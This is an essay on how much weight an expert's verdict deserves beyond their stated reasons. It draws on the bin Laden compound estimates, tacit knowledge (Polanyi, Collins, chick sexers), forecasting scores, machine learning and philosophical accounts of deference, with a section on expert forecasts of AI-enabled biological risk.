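# Whether experts know more than they can communicate, and how much weight their judgement should get

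## The question, and the terms it needs

Expert judgement is the use of a specialist's opinion as evidence about something that the available data do not settle. Doctors, courts, intelligence services and central banks depend on it. An expert usually gives a verdict and some stated reasons. The verdict is the answer to the question, or a probability for that answer. The stated reasons are everything the expert has put into words or data that another person could check. A difficulty arises when the stated reasons seem too weak to support the verdict but the expert stands by it.

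In the spring of 2011 President Obama's advisers were debating whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The CIA had followed a man there whom it believed to be bin Laden's courier. At a meeting in March, the leader of the CIA team searching for bin Laden put the chance at 95 percent. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60. Most estimates in the room were near 80, and a few were as low as 40 or 30. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) takes these figures from Mark Bowden's book on the killing of bin Laden.

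The lead analyst had explained his reasoning. The Associated Press profile *Man who hunted Osama bin Laden* (2011) identifies him only by his middle name, John. It describes the nearly ten years he spent on the search, including close study of how bin Laden had lived in Sudan and Kandahar. He argued that a household of couriers and family with no telephone or internet fitted what he knew of the earlier hideouts. Satellites had photographed a tall man walking in the grounds, but never his face. John's team listed five or six other people who might live there and judged bin Laden the best explanation.

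His colleagues answered this case at length. Robert Cardillo, another veteran analyst, cast doubt on each new piece of evidence, which according to the Sun Journal earned him the nickname "Debbie Downer". Time's *How It Went Down* (2012) counts 40 intelligence reviews, which examined rival hypotheses, above all that the man was someone else. In the last week of April the CIA also set up a red team, a group of analysts assigned to find other explanations. Hickok (2014), in *The Decision in Favor of Operation Neptune Spear*, lists the three they found: bin Laden used the compound but was not there at the time, a different al-Qaeda leader lived there, or the courier had left al-Qaeda and was working for a criminal. The team's own estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the compound ran from 40 to 60 percent. The president called it fifty-fifty and ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there.

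The accounts differ on how confident John was. The Associated Press describes him as "always bullish" but at no more than 80 percent, and Hickok's timeline contains no new figure from him after the red team reported. The problem is clearest if we suppose that the president had asked him once more on 28 April, when everybody present had heard both his reasons and the replies, and that he had again said 95 percent. His number would still have been 35 points above Morell's. How much weight should a listener who had followed the whole argument have given to that difference?

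Morell did not think that anyone had better intelligence than anyone else. Bowden quotes him as saying, "We are all looking at the same things," and he attributed the differences to past experience. His own included the assessment of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, which had made him wary of building on partial information. The lead analyst had spent many years studying one man's habits. That may have taught him to recognise them, but it may also, as some people believed at the time, have led him to find confirmation wherever he looked.

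### Channel or source

On one view of the matter an expert is a channel. The facts leave evidence behind them, the evidence supports arguments, and the expert's opinion comes at the end of the chain. Someone who has heard only the opinion can infer that good arguments probably exist, but someone who already has the arguments learns nothing further from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, defends this view in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He imagines a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager who make equally surprising claims about rocks. If both simply assert the claim, it is sensible to believe the geologist. If both then produce equally good technical cases, with references that check out, the geologist keeps a minor advantage at best. In symbols, with H for the claim in dispute:

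P(H | reasons, verdict) = P(H | reasons)

Yudkowsky says this equation holds only if the listener can follow the arguments and the expert has given all of them, down to each inferential step. He also concedes that practice falls short of this ideal, because a good authority is more likely to know of any counter-evidence, and the strength of a step may rest on intuitions that nobody can reproduce "without the same thirty years of experience".

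The opposing view starts from that concession and treats the expert's opinion as a source in its own right, much like an instrument reading, which no transcript of the expert's reasons can replace. The essay *Expert knowledge* separates an expert's fund of facts from practised judgement and from trained perception, such as a physician's eye for minor signs of disease that a layperson would overlook. Facts can go into a briefing paper, but it is much less clear how trained perception could. Philosophers use the term tacit knowledge for what a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, into words. The textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology*, in its section *Expert Opinion*, defines expert opinion as covering both factual and tacit knowledge that the forecaster needs but "cannot personally supply".

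Philosophers of argument also disagree about whether an expert's word is good evidence at all. Moti Mizrahi, in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, holds that an expert's judgement that something is true does not make it significantly more likely. This is more sceptical than the channel view, which lets a listener infer hidden arguments from a bare opinion. Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, replies that authority can supply reasons for belief that do not depend on the content of what the expert says, though these reasons never justify more confidence than the expert expressed.

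Friedman and Zeckhauser trace differences between estimates to prior assumptions, information and analytic technique. Briefings had probably largely equalised the information in this case, so the rest of the gap between 95 and 60 has to come from assumptions and technique. A listener may trust someone for holding more evidence (a database expert) or for judging it better (an analyst expert), and a full briefing removes only the advantage in evidence. Defenders of the channel view would ask the analyst to state his assumptions and technique as well, and would give no weight to whatever he could not state. Defenders of the source view would say that years on the search had improved both in ways that were never written down.

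In *What Do Experts Know?* (2022), the philosopher Iskra Fileva distinguishes expert knowledge from expert opinion, which she defines as a position that is within an expert's field but falls short of knowledge. She thinks such opinions can arise where the evidence allows more than one rational interpretation. If the Abbottabad evidence was like that, estimates of 95 and 60 percent could both have been reasonable, even if one of the two men was the better guide, and further discussion might not have brought them to agree.

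Residual information is the information an expert's verdict provides about the outcome once we have taken account of the stated reasons and the available data. On the channel view it is zero or negligible, while those who hold the source view expect it to be positive, at least for some experts on some questions.

### Not communicated and not communicable

Two claims about the analyst are easily confused. The weaker is that he knew things he had not told his listeners. He had read for years but could brief them for only a few hours. Some details may have seemed too small to mention, and he may have forgotten where he learned others. The stronger claim is that he knew things he could not have told them however long he talked, because this knowledge was an ability to recognise patterns rather than a set of statements.

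Residual information requires only the weaker claim, that experts know more than they say. A verdict can be worth something beyond the stated reasons because the expert ran out of time to give the rest, so evidence that experts say less than they know is not evidence that they know things nobody could say. An expert's failure to explain a verdict doesn't show hidden knowledge of either kind, because the expert may have no further grounds for it.

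The remedies also differ. If the analyst merely had not said everything, another day of questions would have turned part of his verdict into stated reasons, and the residual information should have shrunk. If he could not say it, more questions would have added little, and his listeners would have had to look at how his earlier verdicts had turned out. An expert can pass on some knowledge only by putting the learner through the same years of training. Such knowledge might as well have been incommunicable to a president who had promised a decision by the next morning.

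### Probability, odds and scores

Morell's 60 percent measured how strongly he believed that bin Laden lived in the compound. It was not a property of the compound, since bin Laden either lived there or did not. Degree of belief is the sense of probability that matters for expert verdicts. Friedman and Zeckhauser show how a bet can reveal it. A person chooses between two bets with the same prize. The first wins if a certain foreign leader falls by the end of the year, and the second wins if the person draws a red marble from an urn with 30 red marbles and 70 black ones. Someone who prefers the first bet believes that the leader's chance of falling is at least 30 percent. If the mix of marbles is changed until the person has no preference, the share of red marbles equals the probability they assign to the leader's fall.

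Odds express the same belief as a ratio, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. Morell's 60 percent is 0.60/0.40, or 1.5 to 1, and the lead analyst's 95 percent is 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

Odds are useful because we can update them by multiplying. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times as often it appears when a claim is true as when it is false, and the new odds are the old odds times this ratio. The tall man who walked in the grounds can serve as an example, with invented numbers. If observers would see such a man at 80 of every 100 compounds that hid bin Laden, and at 20 of every 100 similar compounds that hid somebody else, the likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4. A listener who starts at odds of 1.5 to 1 moves to 6 to 1, or about 86 percent.

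A verdict can be evidence in this way, so the dispute between the two views becomes a question about the size of its likelihood ratio. Among cases where the stated reasons and the objections look as strong as they did over Abbottabad, the analyst might still say 95 percent in 60 percent of those where the lead is good and in 20 percent of those where it is bad. If so, his verdict has a likelihood ratio of 3 even after the reasons are taken into account, and it should move a listener from odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent, to 4.5 to 1, or about 82 percent. If he says 95 percent equally often whether the lead is good or bad, the ratio is 1, the channel view is correct about him, and the listener should stay at 60 percent. Adopting his 95 percent would require a ratio of 19/1.5, or nearly 13. Most of the practical disagreement about experts is about where a given person's ratio falls between 1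 and 13. The confidence of the verdict does not reveal this, because some people say 95 percent about everything.

A record of past verdicts might show how much weight an expert's judgement should get. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an analyst has said 95 percent on 20 occasions, about 19 of those events should have occurred; if only 14 did, the analyst is overconfident. No single event, such as the raid on Abbottabad, can show whether a 95 percent estimate was well calibrated.

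A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose 10 of 40 leads are sound. A forecaster who gives every lead a 25 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing among them. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well forecasts separate good leads from bad. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. (Some writers add up the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) The forecaster who always says 25 percent scores 0.1875. A second forecaster gives 10 of the leads a 70 percent chance, and 7 of them prove sound. The second forecaster gives the other 30 a 10 percent chance, and 3 of them prove sound. These forecasts are just as well calibrated, but they score 0.12 because they do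 more to separate the good leads from the bad.

For a single question the scores look like this:

| Verdict | Odds | Brier score if bin Laden is there | Brier score if he is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.43 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The lead analyst had the best score that night, but this is weak evidence that he knew more than Morell, since a reckless optimist would have scored just as well. The president could have learned far more from a long run of scored forecasts, but Friedman and Zeckhauser report in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the American intelligence services did not systematically assess the accuracy of their estimates. The analyst had a reputation instead. One former boss told the Associated Press that he was "the guy in the room I always listened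 to".

### Why forecasts about AI raise the question sharply

Forecasting whether an AI system would make it much easier for a small group to build a biological weapon takes two kinds of knowledge, and few people have both. An AI researcher, meaning someone who builds or studies these systems, may have a good sense of what next year's models will be able to do. A domain expert, in this case a virologist or a weapons specialist, knows which laboratory steps beginners fail at. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) asks for still more variety on panels that estimate biological risk: people who can judge how much real-world help a test score implies for an attacker, specialists in biological weapons, and practitioners of biodefence. Even within their own field, domain experts find it hard to give well-calibrated numbers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note this difficulty in *Open Problems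 in AI Risk Modeling* for models that break a risk into linked steps and need a probability for each.

Yudkowsky's first condition was a listener who can follow the argument. A virologist usually cannot judge an AI researcher's argument about how fast models will improve, nor can the AI researcher usually judge the virologist's argument about where a culture is likely to fail. Each has to take part of the other's answer on trust, and the official who wants the forecast may be unable to check either. Fileva describes the same problem in the lockdowns of 2020. Epidemiologists recommended lockdowns but were not experts on their economic and psychological effects, so taking their word on the whole question meant relying on partial expertise. A virologist's probability for an AI-assisted outbreak likewise depends partly on an amateur's guess about AI.

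Adding a superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, does not remove the difficulty. Superforecasters know how to handle probabilities but often lack the specialist knowledge. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts, choosing AI risk specialists because telling 24 kinds of risk apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. It accepted that the resulting probabilities might be less well calibrated.

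Sharing the evidence does not end the disagreements either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked and revised, says that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Morell observed the same kind of disagreement, but here there is less prospect of finding out who was right. The report also notes that the field lacks resolved forecasts on which to calibrate anyone. Estimates of AI-enabled cyberattacks can at least draw on decades of recorded incidents, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that no comparable database exists for biological attacks, so experts have to reason about events that have not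 occurred. The advisers who argued over Abbottabad had their answer within days, whereas a virologist's estimate for an attack that nobody has attempted may never be scored.

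## What experts know and cannot say

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science, gave the best-known defence of the idea that people know things they cannot put into words. He starts *The Tacit Dimension* from what he calls the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Thornton (2020), in *tacit knowledge*, lists the abilities people usually cite in support, such as recognising a face, riding a bicycle or diagnosing a patient immediately. If an intelligence analyst's judgement resembles these abilities, no briefing, however long, could have stated all the reasons behind the 95 percent estimate on Abbottabad.

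### What "tell" means

A cyclist can ride well with no idea of how she keeps her balance, or with a wrong idea. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, supplies the physics. A rider who has tipped by an angle α while moving at speed v must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius r that follows

r ∝ v²/α

A cyclist who doubles their speed while leaning at the same angle must follow a curve with four times the radius. Most people who can ride have never seen this rule, and memorising it would not keep anyone upright.

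Polanyi explains this by two kinds of awareness. A cyclist attends to the road (focal awareness) and relies on small muscle movements without attending to them (subsidiary awareness). People can report what they attend to, but they struggle or fail to report what they merely rely on. He thought recognition worked the same way. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) describes how British police had witnesses pick the closest matches for eyes, lips and chin from a file of 550 facial features. The resulting picture was still only one clue among others. Even a real photograph may not be enough. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of him walking.

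Polanyi also cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. People soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not say which syllables they were. But Polanyi notes that anyone could observe the syllables easily once somebody had identified them, so the experiment shows only that these people could not identify them at the time.

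*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises this ambiguity about the slogan as a whole, which could mean that we cannot tell everything we know at any one moment or that we can never tell some of it. Polanyi's reply to one objection suggests that he had a strict standard for telling. The objection is that teachers pass on skills, so it seems they must be able to tell them. Polanyi replied that instructions always leave a gap which the pupil has to cross by his own effort, and that the teacher did not tell him what he finds on the other side. By this standard nobody can fully tell anything, since even a definition ultimately depends on pointing at examples. Polanyi accepted this consequence and called wholly explicit knowledge "unthinkable".

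Thornton is less strict. He agrees that words alone cannot convey some practical knowledge but thinks a demonstration can, as when someone points and says "like this". He also disputes one of Polanyi's medical examples. Polanyi claimed that a map of the body in a thousand thin slices would show the position of every organ, but that someone who knew only the map would still lack the surgeon's knowledge of how the organs lie. Thornton asks why the slices, with information about how they fit together, would not count as that knowledge made explicit.

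Polanyi's standard is too demanding for somebody deciding how much weight to give a verdict. That listener needs enough information to reach the surgeon's answer, even slowly and with a computer, but doesn't need the surgeon's skill. The bicycle formula is useless to a rider but could help an engineer predict whether the rider will fall, and the sociologist Harry Collins has suggested that a robot with fast enough reactions might use it to ride. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that facts about robots cannot change what a human cyclist knows. That is a fair point about knowledge, but residual information depends on what listeners have available, and a working formula adds to that even if the cyclist never reads it.

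### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins argues in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that Polanyi's term covers three different things. Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken only because the person is keeping a secret or does not realise that the listener needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on how our bodies and brains work, as in balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals get it by living there. The economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010) quotes Collins's point that riding in traffic takes collective knowledge as well as balance, because a cyclist has to understand what other road users expect.

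With some effort, people can put relational knowledge into words, at least a piece at a time. Collins thinks scientists can in principle do the same for somatic knowledge, as the formula for balance illustrates, though their account may not help the person with the skill. But he says nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that a future discovery might change this.

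Collins's categories sharpen the earlier distinction between what the Abbottabad analyst had not said and what he could not have said. Anything the analyst left out for lack of time was relational. Collins also observes that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. An expert who says she "just knows" is therefore a poor judge of whether a better interview could help her put that knowledge into words.

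Collins had mixed the kinds together in his first study, *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed physicists who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had operated one in early 1968 and announced it two years later. The case suited his purpose because few scientists were involved, their work was recent, and it was easy to tell whether a laser worked. Someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build one and asked the physicists in detail whom they had talked to and what they had learned.

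Every physicist who built a working copy had got part of what they needed through personal contact rather than from written sources. *Collins*, an online essay about Collins's work, quotes his finding that nobody succeeded when their informant was a "middle man". These results come from a handful of laboratories, and personal contact could have supplied encouragement or spare parts as well as knowledge.

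In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that the laser needs a large capacitor close to its top electrode. Physicists who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor there. Those who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work because the connecting lead was too long and its inductance too high. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not the length of the wire between them. A short instruction to keep that lead short would have supplied the missing knowledge.

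In the early days, some physicists copied short leads from an existing laser design without knowing that the length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether this was knowledge, since apparently nobody had it. That doubt matters less for residual information, because a working laser contained information about the lead that its builder could not have given. An expert's verdict may likewise reflect a regularity that the expert has never noticed.

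A later case shows how long such a detail can stay hidden. Gourlay's *‘Tacit knowledge’* summarises Collins's account of a Russian team that measured the quality of sapphire crystals. Western physicists could not repeat the measurement and did not believe it until the Russians came to Britain and demonstrated it. The Russians then discovered that they did not fully understand their own apparatus. After much joint work, both teams began to see how much depended on the thread that suspended the crystal and on how they prepared that thread.

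Gourlay found eight different uses of "tacit knowledge" in empirical research, and in some of them researchers assume the knowledge exists instead of showing that it does. A lime-kiln operator told an interviewer that the kiln did not sound right and could not say what he heard, but the published account leaves out whether anything was wrong with the kiln. The laser builders' knowledge, by contrast, produced a working laser. Gourlay would keep the term for cases where people's behaviour clearly depended on knowledge they were unaware of.

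### Explanations that are incomplete or wrong

Experts who describe a procedure they know well tend to leave out the choices they make along the way. In a 2012 study of surgical teaching, Richard Clark and colleagues asked trauma surgeons to explain how to insert a temporary shunt into the femoral artery. Surgeons who described it unaided left out nearly 70 percent of the decision steps. A structured interview that took one other surgeon through the procedure decision by decision produced a fuller description. This suggests that much of the missing knowledge was relational in Collins's sense and that better questions could have brought it out, although the researchers did not interview the first group again to check.

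Practice may be one reason for the omissions. Gourlay cites research on doctors whose chains of inference had become short and hard to break into steps, because they no longer worked through knowledge they had once learned explicitly. When an immediate diagnosis ran into trouble, the doctors could go back to the biomedical theory they had been taught, but that theory did not necessarily show how they had reached the first diagnosis.

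An explanation can also be complete but false. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one of their studies, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by offering a plausible theory of why someone would make it.

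The stockings result shows that a sincere explanation can miss the real cause of a choice. It does not show how often experts misreport their reasons, because the shoppers were choosing between identical stockings, with no right answer to find and no expertise to draw on. An expert may have good grounds that her explanation leaves out, so refuting the explanation need not discredit her verdict. But she may also have been swayed, without knowing it, by something as irrelevant as the position of a pair of stockings, and a listener cannot tell from her explanation which is the case.

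### The chick sexers

Philosophers and psychologists have often used the sexing of day-old chicks as their example of a skill that experts cannot explain. Hatcheries want to separate males from females before paying to feed them, and the visible difference is a bump about the size of a pinhead inside the bird's vent. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide, and that they simply look and see a male or a female.

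Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested how much of this skill they could put on a sheet of paper. They watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the parts that mattered in 18 photographs of chicks' genitals. They saw a simple contrast in the circled areas, where the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of it. Some of the other sexers could already put part of the skill into words, describing males as "round" and females as "pointy".

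The two psychologists then recruited 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chicks. They all judged the 18 photographs, half of male chicks and half of female. One group then spent about a minute reading instructions on where to look and what shape to look for, and judged the photographs again in a new order. The other group repeated the test without instructions. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, judged the same photographs. The photographs overrepresented rare and difficult types, so Biederman and Shiffrar also calculated how each group would have scored if every type had appeared as often as it does in commercial flocks.

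| Group | First test | Second test | Score adjusted to commercial flocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with instructions | 60.5% | 84% | 89.8% after instruction |
| Novices without instructions | 59.0% | 54.1% | not reported |
| Professional sexers | 72% | no second test | 84.1% |

The pattern of the novices' mistakes is better evidence than their accuracy alone that they had picked up what the professionals knew. Across the 18 photographs, the correlation between the novices' accuracy and the professionals' rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 afterwards, which means that both groups then mostly failed on the same pictures. Squaring these correlations shows that the novices' results could predict 4 percent of the variation in the professionals' results before the instructions and 67 percent afterwards.

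The novices had not become chick sexers, however. Professionals reported a best accuracy of over 99 percent with live birds, at nearly 1,000 an hour. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect the photographs lacked information that a sexer gets by squeezing the bump and watching it change shape. They had also found their rule partly by studying the 18 photographs they used to test the novices, so it might do somewhat worse on new ones.

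The last few percentage points of accuracy were valuable too. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each error, so a sexer earned nothing until he was right more than 97 percent of the time (35/36). The sexers said they reached 95 percent in two or three months, but learning all the rare types took years. One page of instructions conveyed the main cue, but the experiment did not show how much of the rest anyone could write down.

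Accounts of the training differ as well. None of Biederman and Shiffrar's professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram when they learned, but Thornton, drawing on a history of the trade, says that sexers often learned from diagrams and outgrew them. If so, some sexers who could not explain their skill may once have been able to.

### Learning the skill from examples

The method Biederman and Shiffrar used on Carlson came from the engineering of expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as rules such as "if the bump is convex, then the chick is male". In the 1970s and 1980s engineers built such programs by interviewing specialists, writing down rules, running the rules on cases and going back to ask about the errors. The interviews were slow and the rules had gaps, a problem that became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. As the surgeons' omissions and the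 shoppers' mistaken explanations show, an engineer who asks an expert for her rules may get a fraction of them, mixed with others she does not use. In 2014 the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the wider difficulty of automating tasks that people can do but cannot describe.

Machine learning avoids the interview. A learning program needs a set of cases, each with a label giving the right answer, and it adjusts its own rule until its answers fit the labels. A very simple version for chicks might measure the roundness of the bump, x₁, and its size, x₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and turns the total into a probability that the chick is male:

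s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Both weights start at zero, so p is 50 percent for every bird. Suppose the first example is a male with a roundness of 0.8 and a size of 0.5. The label y is 1 for a male and 0 for a female, and the program adds (y − p)x to each weight. The weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the same bird, s is now 0.445 and p rises to about 61 percent. A round female would push the weights back down. After thousands of examples, the weights reflect how well roundness and size separate the sexes, although nobody has stated a rule. The programmer then checks the result on birds that were not used in training, because a program can fit its examples and still fail on new ones.

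Modern neural networks apply the same principle to millions of weights or more. They can start from the pixels of a photograph, so nobody has to specify in advance that the bump matters. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in 2016, learned first from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its designers did not need strong players to explain why one position looked better than another.

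An expert's skill may therefore still be recoverable from behaviour, even if the expert cannot put it into words. What the program learns depends on the labels. If the labels are a sexer's verdicts, it learns to imitate the sexer, mistakes included. If they come from cutting the birds open, which sexers sometimes did to settle a disagreement, it learns whatever in the photographs predicts sex. Good performance on labels from dissection shows that the photographs contain information about sex, but the program may be using a different method from the expert's.

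Recovering this knowledge also requires inputs that contain what the expert perceives. A program trained on still photographs could not learn what a chick sexer feels with a thumb. The program also needs many similar cases, and this requirement is harder to meet for most of the experts in this report. Hatcheries produce chicks by the million, but the Abbottabad analyst had only one fugitive and a few earlier hideouts to learn from. Virologists have no collection of AI-assisted attacks labelled as successes or failures.

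A trained model's weights are not reasons in the ordinary sense, and its builders may be unable to explain them. But other people can run the model and check its answers, so its output counts as available data. If the model has fully captured an expert's skill, her judgement adds no further information, even if the skill still feels mysterious to her. Whether experts add anything to trained models is a statistical question, and answering it requires cases with known outcomes.

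### Knowledge that belongs to a community

Collins argues that this method cannot capture some kinds of knowledge. He holds that people acquire collective knowledge only by taking part in the life of a community, and in 1990 he argued that computers could not acquire it because nobody can bring them up in one. His main example is language. In the passage that Knowledge Problem quotes, he says that no individual decides what counts as correct speech, because speakers as a group keep changing it, and that each of us can only "borrow" the knowledge.

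Large language models are evidence against this argument. They learn by predicting what comes next in enormous quantities of text, and nobody gives them the rules of usage. They now write fluently in many styles and usually suit their wording to the occasion, though they did not grow up among speakers. If taking part in a community means living in it, then much of written language can be learned without taking part.

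Collins could reply that the text is itself a product of communal life, so a model depends on the community just as he says people do. This seems right, but it gives up part of the original claim, because it means that a record of what the members do can sometimes stand in for membership. The remaining dependence is that, when usage changes, a model needs new text from people who are still talking to one another.

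Collins's example of baking supports the same conclusion. He accepts that machines can take over much of a master baker's work but says that judging whether a loaf is good enough remains a collective matter. A program could probably learn that standard from a long record of loaves that bakers accepted and rejected, but it would go on applying the old standard after tastes changed unless somebody kept adding new verdicts.

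His argument is stronger where practitioners leave no record. Physicists who relied only on written sources failed to build a TEA laser, and the circuit diagram omitted at least one detail they needed, the length of an electrical lead. A model trained only on such diagrams would also have lacked that information, though a model trained on photographs of working and failed lasers might have found the pattern. Communities differ in how much they write down, and a model can't learn from cases the collective knowledge that a community uses without leaving any record.

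Collins and his colleague Robert Evans use the term interactional expertise for the ability to talk about a field as its practitioners do without being able to practise it. A sociologist who spends years among physicists, for example, may learn to discuss their experiments competently but still be unable to run one. Collins and Evans think people can acquire this ability only by talking with experts, not from books. If they are right, an AI researcher could learn to judge a virologist's argument without doing lab work, but would learn more from long conversations with virologists than from their papers.

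## Whether an expert's verdict adds anything to the expert's reasons

The philosopher Ned Hall calls someone a database expert if we trust them because they have more evidence, and an analyst expert if we trust them because they judge evidence better. A clerk who has just looked up a patient's blood count is a database expert on it. A haematologist who reads the same printout as the patient has no more data than he does, but she knows what the numbers mean, so she is an analyst expert. Hall's own subject, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), was the principle that connects rational belief with objective chance, the sense in which a coin can have a 50 percent chance of heads whatever anyone thinks. He thinks we should trust chance the way we trust an analyst expert, as a guide to how strongly other evidence supports an outcome.

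### Deference as a formula

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, makes the same division without Hall's terms. Somebody who defers completely to a weather forecaster defers to her information and also to her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. If her probability of rain is 60 percent, so is his. In symbols:

P(H | the expert's probability for H is p) = p

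This version handles one proposition at a time. In another version, the listener adopts the expert's whole set of probabilities at once. Gallow, in *Local and global deference*, argues that the two versions differ only in a special kind of case, which Haim Gaifman discovered, so the simpler version is enough for most purposes.

The formula fails when the listener knows something relevant that the expert does not. Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds while the forecaster, unaware of this, puts the chance of rain at 5 percent. He should not adopt her 5 percent, but he should not ignore her either. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding:

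P(H | the expert's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

P′ stands for all the expert's probabilities, including those she would have if she learned various things, and X is the listener's extra evidence. If learning about the seeding would move her from 5 percent to 40 percent, the listener's probability should be 40 percent. He still relies on her as an analyst, but no longer as a database expert. If they can talk, he can tell her about the seeding and ask again.

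Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If the forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, her listener should conclude that she had gone mad. Even a perfect adviser does not deserve absolute trust, because no listener can be certain that the adviser is perfect.

Modest experts, who are unsure whether they are the person to trust, also pose a technical problem. Suppose a listener wonders whether Bob or Carol is the real expert, and Bob thinks there is an 80 percent chance that he is. If the listener assumes that Bob is the expert, the listener must put that probability at 100 percent, but deferring to Bob means adopting his 80. The usual fix is to use the probabilities Bob would have if he were told that he is the expert. According to *Deference done better*, this fix lets a listener defer to someone he considers an anti-expert, a person whose opinions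 mislead. The paper proposes defining deference to someone as preferring, for any decision, to use their opinions rather than your own.

### When the reasons make the verdict redundant

The deference formula describes a listener who has only the expert's number. Usually the listener has also heard her reasons, and needs to know whether the number adds anything to them. If it doesn't, philosophers and statisticians say that the reasons screen off the number. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, gives an example from the 2008 American election. Voters in Massachusetts were much more likely than voters in Alabama to choose Barack Obama, but among voters who supported abortion rights, the rate was roughly the same in both states. Someone who knows that a voter supports abortion rights therefore learns almost nothing more about how that person voted from knowing their state.

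The stated reasons screen off the verdict in the same way if

P(H | reasons, verdict) = P(H | reasons)

and this holds whether the expert says yes or no. To test it we need to compare cases in which the stated reasons are equally good, much as the election example compares voters who share a view on abortion.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 similar claims are true, so the prior probability is 20 percent. The expert offers reasons of a certain strength for 120 of the 200 true claims and 160 of the 800 false ones, so those reasons have a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3. Of these 280 claims, the expert says yes to 60 percent of the true ones and 30 percent of the false ones.

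| Claims | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| With these stated reasons | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| With these reasons, expert says yes | 72 | 48 | 60% |
| With these reasons, expert says no | 48 | 112 | 30% |

The listener starts at odds of 0.25 to 1, multiplies them by 3 for the reasons and by 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the yes, and arrives at 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent. The rise from 43 to 60 percent comes from the information the verdict adds to the reasons. If the verdict had added nothing to the reasons, the last two rows would both be 43 percent.

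The second ratio has to come from claims with the same stated reasons. A different expert might say yes whenever her reasons are this good and no otherwise. Over all 1,000 claims, she would say yes to 60 percent of the true ones and 20 percent of the false ones, a ratio of 3. A listener who multiplied the odds by 3 for her reasons and by 3 again for her verdict would reach a probability of 69 percent. The right answer is still 43 percent, because her verdict adds no information to her reasons.

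In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Moti Mizrahi argues that people who have independent evidence should "cut the middleman" and use it directly instead of appealing to an expert. This is good advice if they have all the evidence the expert used and can interpret it as well as the expert can, but either condition may not hold.

### Evidence the listener has not seen

The epistemologist Richard Feldman is known for the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence". If an expert says yes, that is a reason to think she has seen something that supports yes, and so, on Feldman's view, a reason to believe yes. This would explain why the expert in the table does better than her stated reasons, since she may have read reports that she did not mention.

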